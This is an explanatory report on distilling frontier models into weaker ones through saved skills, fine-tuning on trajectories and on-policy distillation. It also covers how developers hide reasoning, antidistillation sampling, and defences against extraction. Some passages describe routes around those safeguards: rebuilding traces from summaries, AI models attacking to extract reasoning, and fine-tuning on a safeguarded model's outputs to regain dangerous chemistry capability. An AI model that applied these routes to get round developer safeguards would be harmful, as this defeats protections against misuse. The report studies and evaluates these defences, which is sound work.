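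But adding the missing steps makes a skill longer, and a small model may fail to follow a long procedure. On the Treasury documents, Tang and colleagues' smallest model wrote a text-search skill that raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. The same skill lowered the smallest model's own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, and the larger model's skill lowered it to 25.4%. Partway through a long document, the small model stopped following the search procedure and went back to its usual way of reading. It could write a good procedure but not carry it out, so better writing alone is unlikely to help it, though moving the procedure into code might, as it did on ALFWorld.

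Large collections also make it harder for an agent to choose the right skill. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write functions from each record separately, without grouping similar ones, the library grew from 5 functions to 43. GPT-4o's success on ALFWorld fell to 53.0%, compared with 96.3% with no library, because it kept choosing the wrong version of a function. SkillOpt, WikiSkill and PASE put the right skills into the prompt from the start, so their results are optimistic for a user whose agent must first find the right skill in a folder of fifty.

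The user may have to change scaffolds as well as models, for instance if the old scaffold works only with the frontier developer's models. Yang and colleagues tested whether skills transfer between scaffolds by running GPT-5.5 in two programming scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A spreadsheet skill developed in Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, as much as a skill developed in Claude Code did. A mathematics skill developed in Codex added only 1.6 points in Claude Code, compared with about 16 for one developed there. Retrained models can also depend on a scaffold, but a skill is at least easy to edit, and the weaker model can keep revising it after access to the frontier model ends.

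## Training a weaker model on a stronger model's trajectories

The programmer can retrain her weaker model on the logs of the frontier model's work instead of giving it instructions to read. Researchers call this trajectory distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. It takes more effort than saving a skill, but the prompt no longer needs to include the instructions, so the student can't load the wrong file or lose its place in a long procedure.

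### The procedure

The first step is to collect records. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a trajectory as

τ = (s, u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T))

where s stands for the scaffold's standing instructions, u for the task, each a for an action by the model and each o for what came back. If the frontier model starts on the rounding fault by opening the tax routine, that is a₀, and the text of the routine is o₀.

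Many attempts fail, and a student trained on failed attempts may learn their mistakes, so the second step is usually to discard the failures. For *RepoEviAgent* (2026), a set of questions about large programs, GLM-5.3 attempted each question four times, with up to 250 turns per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the attempts against a list of requirements, and the researchers kept only those that met every compulsory requirement. The yield can be low. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Kimi K2.5 made up to four attempts at each of 10,000 computer tasks and produced about 2,000 usable trajectories.

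The third step is fine-tuning. The student reads each trajectory up to the point where the teacher acted, and a program adjusts the student's parameters θ to make the teacher's next action more likely. The program minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(aₜ | s, u, a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every action in every trajectory, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's action. If the student gives a 2% chance to opening the tax routine, that action adds 3.9 to the sum. Once training has raised the chance to 60%, it adds only 0.5. The largest corrections therefore come where the student would have done something else. The student doesn't learn to predict the observations, since the computer will supply them. *SODA* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as the usual method when a developer lets customers see only the teacher's text.

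Some developers then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts tasks itself, a program scores the results, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. A user who loses access to the teacher can continue this stage, which doesn't need it, provided a program can check the results.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights θ, so it affects every later call, whereas a prompt affects only the calls that include it. Later training on other material can weaken the effect of fine-tuning.

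### From imitating style to imitating reasoning

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But adding more ChatGPT text did not improve the models' scores on factual questions, general knowledge and programming, and some scores fell. In one example, the best of these models answered a question about learning algorithms with a confident list that had ChatGPT's layout but completely wrong content.

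In the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write roughly 6,000 questions and answers of a single type, on facts from Wikipedia. A model trained on these improved a great deal on such questions and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. So imitation could transfer a narrow ability even in 2023, but not general competence. Starting from a larger student helped much more than adding imitation data.

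By 2025, the student models were stronger and the teacher models output their reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They removed most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then selected 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

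On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, training raised the student's score from 8 correct answers to 15. It got 17 when the researchers made it think for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini got 18, so training closed 70% of the gap, or 90% with the extra thinking. The untrained model did not catch up even when it voted over as many as 64 answers, so using more computation to answer doesn't by itself explain the gain.

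The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Training on a random 1,000 examples gave 11 correct answers out of 30, while training on the full collection gave 16 but took more than fifty times the computing. With so few problems, chance could account for some of these differences. Only about 54% of the selected traces reached the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason during its original training and that the traces merely activated this ability, which would explain why flawed examples still worked. If they are right, the method depends on a student that can already almost do the task, which also fits what Gudibande and colleagues found with weaker students.

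A user with limited access could copy part of this selection by running her own model on the questions first and sending the frontier model only those her own model gets wrong.

### How many agent trajectories it takes

An agent has to act on what it finds, so its records are longer and harder to collect than solutions to maths problems. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to generate and attempt 3,000 tasks on six websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Gemini also graded the attempts, using notes on what a correct result should look like, and passed 2,322 of them, which averaged seven steps each. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on the passing attempts and then tested it alone.

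| Test | Before training | After training | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena: new tasks on the training websites | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| VisualWebArena: tasks that depend on images | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 26% |
| MiniWoB: very short web tasks | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 50% |
| WorkArena: tasks on a business platform | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| WorkArena++: longer tasks on that platform | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |

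The business platform, ServiceNow, appears in none of the trajectories, which makes it the closest equivalent so far to the payroll fault that nothing in the programmer's folder describes. The student still closed 39% of the gap there without any help, which it could not have done with memorised solutions. But some of the gain may not have required Gemini, because Lù and Reddy did not train a comparison student on its own successful attempts.

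The student closed much less of the gap on the longer tasks. A likely reason, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, is that a student learns only from situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never made, it faces a situation its training didn't cover and is likely to make another. Long tasks give it more chances to make such mistakes.

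Lù and Reddy also varied the number of trajectories. With 285, the student scored about 32% on WebArena, one point more than without training. It scored 37.0% with 715, 40.2% with 1,430 and 41.5% with all 2,322. When they included failed attempts, the student had 2,999 trajectories but scored 37.0%, the same as with 715 successful ones. More trajectories of the same kind would probably have added little, though more varied ones might have helped more.

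Some collections of programming trajectories are far larger. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) provides more than 200,000 trajectories from two open-weight teachers, and a student trained on them solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified. According to the paper, such students probably inherit their teachers' biases and errors. A small coding model can get most of the way to that 61.7% with only a few hundred trajectories.

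### A coding model trained on 576 trajectories

Thangarajah and colleagues had GLM-4.7 work on GitHub issues in Claude Code, first writing a plan for each issue and then following it. They kept the 576 trajectories that ended in a correct repair. They trained one student on only the 14,162 planning turns and another on all 36,259 planning and execution turns. Both students started as Qwen3-Coder-30B, the executor in the same researchers' planning experiment. The researchers tested both on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, with no help from GLM-4.7.

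| Training | No plan before starting | Own plan first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution turns | 52.8% | 55.8% |

The student trained on both kinds of turn solved 279 of the 500 issues using its own plans. The untrained model had solved 289 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new plan for every issue. One round of training therefore helped nearly as much as having a frontier model plan every issue, and the benefit remains after access to the frontier model ends.

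The planning turns alone added 11 points even when the student wrote no plan, which is odd. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that the student had absorbed the scaffold's habits, such as how finely to divide the work and when to stop exploring and act. GLM-4.7's planning took about 25 turns per issue, and planning in Claude Code can involve a lot of searching through the program, so the student probably learned to use Claude Code's tools to find faults, which may explain the gain more simply. Thangarajah and colleagues also conclude that only the second student learned to use a written plan, because planning first added three points to its score and nothing to the other's. Those three points are 15 issues in single runs, so the difference may be luck.

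These results don't show how much of GLM-4.7's ability the students acquired, because Thangarajah and colleagues give no score for GLM-4.7. They also point out that keeping only successful repairs favours easier issues.

### What happens in another scaffold

In Claude Code, training on both kinds of turn added 10.0 points without a plan and 7.6 with the student's own plan. In OpenCode, which the student had never used, it added 1.6 and 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. In mini-swe-agent, it added 3.8 and 5.2 points. The larger gains highlighted in the paper, 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, include the benefit of planning because they compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. The student did at least as well in a newer version of Claude Code, scoring 57.2% when it planned first, so ordinary updates to a scaffold may not hurt performance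 much.

Thangarajah and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained. Two of these teams had collected their trajectories in OpenHands, a popular open-source scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| The same after training by Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
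| The same after training by SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scored 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, but part of the drop is because even the untrained model does worse in mini-swe-agent. Training added 24.5 points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so about a quarter of the gain carried over. The SWE-Lego model's results are less predictable. It gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, but scored only 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

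Training on a mixture of formats did not solve the problem either. A fifth model, Nex-N1, was trained this way and scored 50.8% in Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

This limits how much we can infer about a student's general ability from its score in one scaffold, but it is a small obstacle for a user, who can keep the scaffold in which she collected the records. OpenHands is free to copy, and Thangarajah and colleagues showed that even Claude Code can run with another company's model.

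### When a stronger teacher is a worse teacher

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best available model produces the best training material by training ten student models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One comparison was between solutions from a large teacher (Qwen2.5-72B) and a small one (Qwen2.5-3B). The other was between solutions with long reasoning, including second thoughts and corrections, and solutions with short reasoning. The table gives average scores on five maths tests for five of the students.

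| Student | Large teacher | Small teacher | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The paper's summary says that students of up to three billion parameters don't reliably benefit from either long reasoning or large teachers. The evidence is stronger for long reasoning than for large teachers, whose disadvantage had disappeared for students with three billion parameters. Student size may not be the underlying cause, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did much better than a general model of the same size. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average score to 45.9, higher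 than using either kind alone.

Later work suggests that very small students can still learn something from a frontier teacher. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, training on Gemini's trajectories raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on WebArena from 24.1% to 35.2%, and a 2-billion-parameter student's from 3.1% to 9.2%. These gains closed 41% and 13% of the gap to Gemini, compared with 52% for the 9-billion-parameter student. More material may not help the smallest models much. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains single models on the discussions of agent teams, found that a 0.6-billion-parameter student stopped benefiting, and sometimes got worse, when the teams grew beyond five agents.

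*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's size and test scores can be poor guides to its usefulness. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning lost all of that improvement after training this way with a 7-billion-parameter teacher whose test scores were slightly higher. The teacher came from the same training pipeline as the student's earlier version, so training moved the student back towards that version's behaviour.

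According to Li, Zuo and colleagues, a useful teacher reasons much like the student and can do something the student hasn't been trained to do. A teacher that doesn't meet the first condition can still work, because they rescued failing runs by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text. Most users of open-weight models can also choose a student well above three billion parameters, so the gap between teacher and student mainly restricts people who need a very small model.

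### Whether the teacher's text is enough

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Distillation in its original sense trains the student to match all of these probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the objective as a sum over positions in the text of a divergence between the teacher's probabilities q and the student's p, usually

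D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher is writing "move the rounding to the" and gives 60% to "end", 30% to "total" and 10% to everything else. A customer who sees only the text sees "end". In the formula, q becomes 1 for that token and 0 for all others, which leaves −log p("end"), the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) says that the original form of distillation is impossible through the leading developers' interfaces, which don't reveal the probabilities it requires. Whether this makes much difference is disputed.

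The best evidence that on-policy distillation is more efficient than fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers a training service. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model reached 60% on AIME. By extrapolation, reaching 70% this way would have taken about two million prompts. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts and cut the additional computing by a factor of 9 to 30. The company also cites results from the Qwen team, where on-policy distillation raised a student from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 processor-hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%.

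These savings may not come from the probabilities alone, because the student also practises on its own text instead of the teacher's. All the tests were in mathematics and science, and Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the teacher's marks become less reliable further into a long answer, so agents may benefit less. The method also requires the teacher throughout training, so a user whose access has ended can't use it.

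Thinking Machines Lab notes that a teacher's sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, so training on the text aims at the same result as training on the probabilities. A student trained only on the text needs more examples but can eventually learn as much. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) suggests that the probabilities help most where the correct output varies a lot. Much of an agent's output, such as file names and tool calls, probably varies little, so the probabilities may help less there.

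The results from *s1* and from Lù and Reddy are stronger evidence that text is enough, at least for a limited field. Both studies used only text from a closed Gemini model. *s1* closed 70% of the gap with 1,000 examples, and Lù and Reddy closed 52% with 2,322. One person could feasibly collect that many examples in a few weeks, although developers' terms generally forbid using them to build competing models.

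People disagree more about how much distillation helps whole companies, which has become a political question since Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that with enough outputs and computing power, a developer can replicate a model's core capabilities from its outputs alone, but it offers no measurements. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text only gives a model a good start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek, for example, trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's traces. The researcher Nathan Lambert largely agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance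 uplift it gives*, but thinks a frontier teacher is very useful when a developer enters a new field.

The sceptics make a good case about companies that can afford long reinforcement learning, but it applies less well to someone who wants one ability and has little computing power. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to build on, and if the student never completes a task, a teacher's trajectories can supply its first successes. On the longer ServiceNow tasks, training on Gemini's trajectories raised the 9-billion-parameter student from 4 of 185 tasks to 18, but the 2-billion-parameter student completed none before or after.

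The trajectories in these web experiments included the teacher's written reasoning, which many frontier developers now hide. Lambert expects answers without this reasoning to be very hard to train on. When Lù and Reddy removed it from their trajectories, the student's gain on WebArena fell to a quarter of what it had been.

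## What still transfers when the reasoning is hidden

The programmer's logs would lack the reasoning too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers see only a summary of it. Suppose she asks her frontier model why some customers pay a cent too much. The model first attributes the error to the currency conversion, rules that out, finds that the tax routine rounds every line, and rejects one repair because it would break refunds. She sees the files it opens, the tests it runs, its final answer, and a short summary of its reasoning, perhaps "checking where the rounding happens". The mistake about currency and the rejected repair may appear only in the full trace.

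OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the withheld reasoning "protected reasoning" and warns that it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimates from token counts that GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning is about four times as long as the summaries customers see.

A student trained only on the actions has to learn to go straight from the customer's complaint to the tax routine. A student trained on the full trace learns smaller steps, each of which makes the next easier to predict, and also learns how to recover from a wrong first guess. A summary of the trace keeps the main steps but tends to leave out how to recover from a wrong guess.

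### Summaries against full traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, measured how much this loss weakens a student model. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, did programming and defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI trained one copy of a base model on the summaries that customers can see and another on the full traces, then trained both with light reinforcement learning.

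The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the experiment. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. The budget is a weighted count of the tokens the student could use.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
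|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, the full traces added 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning. The teacher's work was defensive, yet its traces improved the student's score on a test of attacks. OpenAI concludes that a student trained on enough full traces, even of authorised work, learns skills that go beyond that work.

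At the smallest token budget, the student trained on summaries did better, probably because the other student had learned to reason at length, like its teacher, and ran out of tokens before finishing. If so, hiding the traces mainly holds back people who can let their models run for longer.

A serious gap in the experiment is that it gives no score for the same student trained with reinforcement learning alone, without any teacher data. If that score were 25% on ExploitBench, the summaries would have added about one point and the full traces 11, so hiding the traces would have prevented nearly all the transfer. If it were 5%, the summaries would have added 21 points and the full traces 31, so two thirds of the benefit would have passed through the summaries. The rise from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro shows how much reinforcement learning can do, so the missing score could be high.

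OpenAI also used only one student and one training procedure, and says it will test others. Anthropic has published a similar comparison. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, again a difference of about nine points. The report doesn't include the student's score before training, and a student that scores 71.8% after training on summaries may already have been a strong programmer.

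### What students learn from the visible part

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) report their student models' scores before training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

| Training material | Qwen3-4B on AppWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 18% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B and short summaries of its reasoning | 35% |
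| Visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna and the summaries OpenAI provides | 48% |

Actions alone more than doubled the scores of both the student and a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which rose from 12% to 25%. The summaries added even more, so a developer that wanted to make its model hard to imitate would have a reason to withhold the summaries too, although its customers would then see even less of what the model is doing.

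With Luna as the teacher, Qwen3-4B also rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified. Luna alone scored 63.6% in the handover experiment by Ganz and colleagues. If that score applies here, the student closed about 40% of the gap with Luna without seeing its full reasoning. The estimate is rough because the two experiments probably used different scaffolds, and some of the gain may come from practice with the tools.

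Researchers disagree about how long the advantage of full traces lasts. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most researchers test defences too early, straight after the student has learned from the teacher's text. In their mathematics experiments, students trained on material derived from summaries and answers were behind students trained on full traces at that point, but did about as well after reinforcement learning. Both groups did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, the comparison missing from OpenAI's results.

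Their explanation is that a teacher's text lets the student solve a wider range of problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable. If so, even quite poor teaching material can work.

OpenAI's results only partly fit this. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning narrowed the difference between the two students from 11.8 to 7.8 points, but on ExploitBench the difference grew from 6.4 to 9.8. The experiments also differ greatly in scale. Javaheri and colleagues could run reinforcement learning only on models of up to three billion parameters, and a maths answer is short compared with a security task that may take half a million tokens. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light, so a longer run might have reduced the difference further. For long tasks, the evidence so far suggests that hiding the traces slows a student down, but nobody has shown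 how much of the delay a well-funded developer could remove.

Researchers have also rebuilt useful training traces from answers and summaries alone. A student that Zhang and colleagues trained on such traces scored 52.4% on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 16.4% for one trained on the answers and summaries themselves. The gain over no training is probably well below this 36-point difference, because training on bare answers can make a model worse. Such training lowered another of their students' scores from 71.2% to 61.0%.

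### Outputs that make poor teaching material

A developer can also show the reasoning but change it so that a student learns less from it. The best-known method, *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), makes the teacher less likely to choose words that would be especially useful to a student. In a talk, one of the method's developers described a setting in which the teacher still got 80% of problems right, while the accuracy of a student trained on its traces fell from 62% to about 45%. The altered traces looked mostly normal but contained odd fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

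Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give a general form for such defences:

π_released(y | x) ∝ π_teacher(y | x) · e^(−λ v(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible output, and each π is the probability that a model assigns to that output. The value v measures how much a student would learn from the output, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ = 0, the teacher writes as usual, and as λ rises, the most instructive outputs become rarer.

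The developer doesn't know which student an imitator will train, so it estimates v with a small model of its own. Antidistillation sampling calculates how far one training step on the output would improve that small model, which is slow. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, the difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the small model give to the output. The formula then simplifies to

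π_released ∝ π_teacher^(1−λ) · π_small^λ

which is a compromise between the two models, known as a product of experts. Suppose the teacher would choose between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the small model with 20% and 80%. With λ = 0.5, both words become equally likely. The teacher loses some of its preference exactly where it differs from the weaker model, which protects its knowledge but can also make its answers worse.

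Earlier tests of such defences assumed a passive student, one that learns equally from every example it receives. Allouah and colleagues also tested an adaptive student, which gives more weight to more useful examples. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B.

| Problems | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Teacher's running time |
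|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| School maths | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| School maths | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| Competition maths | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| Competition maths | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| Competition maths | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

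On school maths, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. It also lowered the teacher's score by 5 points, so a developer would nearly triple the running time for a defence that hurts its customers about as much as its imitators. The product of experts does a little better on this comparison, and a model that graded the traces also rated its traces easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues regard their adaptive results as a lower bound on what a student can recover, because they tested only one way for the student to adapt.

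Reinforcement learning weakens these defences further. When Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling strongly enough to cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% or even 30%, the students still caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces. Only a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, too much for anyone to pay to use it, had a lasting effect.

A newer method, from *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), changes the style of the traces. Automatic paraphrasing did not make them useful again for training a student model on school maths, which counts against the common expectation that rewording removes the effect of such changes. But all these results come from mathematics, where the teacher can add odd material to its reasoning and still give the right answer. An agent has less freedom because details such as file names and test commands must be correct for its work to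 succeed.

### How much the developers' own defences stop

Leading developers mostly rely on hiding the traces and blocking attempts to obtain them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. These measures include classifiers that detect attempts to extract reasoning, limits on which accounts and models can use stored reasoning, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract it. 许 adds that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. The company is concerned about distillation partly because developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their capabilities.

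OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models try to extract reasoning. The models had the same information as an outside user and could change their approach after each response. 日本時事新聞 reports the average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

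Both the model and the defences changed between the two columns, so the fall doesn't show the effect of the new defences alone. A success rate of 0.2% is one attempt in 500, which still matters if someone can make thousands of attempts. OpenAI therefore also looks for groups of coordinated accounts, and closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

These are large improvements, but they measure how much reasoning gets out, which is only loosely related to how capable the resulting student becomes. If a company had been harvesting a million traces, a 99% cut would leave it with 10,000, ten times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues needed to train a strong maths student. Anthropic's figure can also include only the harvesting that Anthropic detects. Even a perfect defence would leave an imitator with the summaries, which in OpenAI's own experiment means a score of 26.2% on ExploitBench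 instead of 36.0%.

### Costs to legitimate users

Many scaffolds shorten the earlier part of a conversation to save room, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting long test results. OpenAI now ties the hidden reasoning to the exact conversation that produced it, so if a scaffold changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which uses extra tokens and time and can lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations.

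Anthropic's restrictions have also forced some developers to change their programs. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but customers can still have to pay for a blocked request, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). OpenAI has not published a comparable rate for wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞.

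Blocking distillers also costs the developer money, because they are paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away meaningful revenue, trillions of tokens' worth. It also warns that distillers can move to a less protected model, so one company's defences achieve little unless others adopt them.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to supervise agents. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it a harmful process may run longer before anyone notices. O'Shei offers no measurements, and a summary may reveal some of these problems. But the objection is a good one for long jobs, where a summary is most likely to leave out when the agent changed course. Javaheri and colleagues note that hiding the full trace can also keep passwords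 and other secrets from leaking through the reasoning, which benefits customers too.

### Plans and skills stay visible

Hiding the reasoning doesn't change what the programmer can save as a plan or a skill. The researchers asked for the plans and skills that helped weaker models and got them as answers, so those models never needed the reasoning behind them. Half-finished work is also still useful without the reasoning, as the handovers from GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

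A developer can't easily remove the useful content from such answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which is equally valuable to a researcher and to someone collecting training material. Leaving out steps would harm both. The programmer's procedure for testing invoices must also be complete for a person or a weaker model to follow it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning but to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, so the programmer can still ask the frontier model for a complete method.

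Restricting a topic blocks plans and skills as well as reasoning, because the model withholds its answer too. Javaheri and colleagues consider such restrictions worthwhile in a field such as cybersecurity, and cite a report by Anthropic that Fable 5's safeguards stopped a rival developer from using the model to improve the cyber capabilities of the rival's own model. The restrictions also block legitimate questions in the field, so a developer can reasonably apply them to only a few subjects.

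## Dangerous tasks where planning is or is not the hard part

Nearly all the gains reported so far come from harmless tasks, such as repairing software or ordering goods on a copy of a website. Developers restrict frontier models because of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. A frontier model's plan makes these dangerous tasks easier only for someone who can carry out a good plan but can't write one.

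### Four obstacles

A person or a model can fail at a task for at least four reasons, and a saved plan helps with some much more than with others.

| Obstacle | Harmless example | What a saved plan can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Locating the one routine, among thousands, that rounds wrongly | Name the target, if the frontier model has already found it |
| Knowing the steps | Changing the rounding without breaking refunds | List the steps in order |
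| Executing many steps without a serious mistake | Moving ten years of accounts to a new system | Add checks, though the executor stays as error-prone as before |
| Physical skill | Replacing a cracked laptop screen | Describe the movements, which the user still has to practise |

Success on a long job depends as much on execution as on knowing the steps. Suppose a job has n steps, and at each one the model has a probability c of choosing the right action and a probability e of carrying it out correctly. If a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is

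(c × e)ⁿ

A perfect plan makes c equal to 1, which raises the chance of success to eⁿ. A model that chooses correctly 90% of the time and executes correctly 99% of the time would finish 10% of 20-step jobs alone and 82% with a perfect plan. A model that chooses correctly 99% of the time and executes correctly 90% of the time would also finish 10% alone, but only 12% with the plan. Real agents do better on long jobs because they correct some of their mistakes, but two models with the same score can still gain very different amounts from the same plan.

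The obstacle also depends on the user. A technician repairing an unfamiliar laptop lacks only the steps, while most accountants would also lack the skill.

### Evidence on misuse

Safeguarding each model separately doesn't contain all of the risk. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model in a dangerous area of chemistry.

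That 40% is close to the 39% that Lù and Reddy's web agent recovered on a business platform missing from its training material. One result in one area of chemistry is limited evidence, but it counts against the hope that training transfers only harmless abilities. The result compares models with each other, so it doesn't show what a person could make with the model's help.

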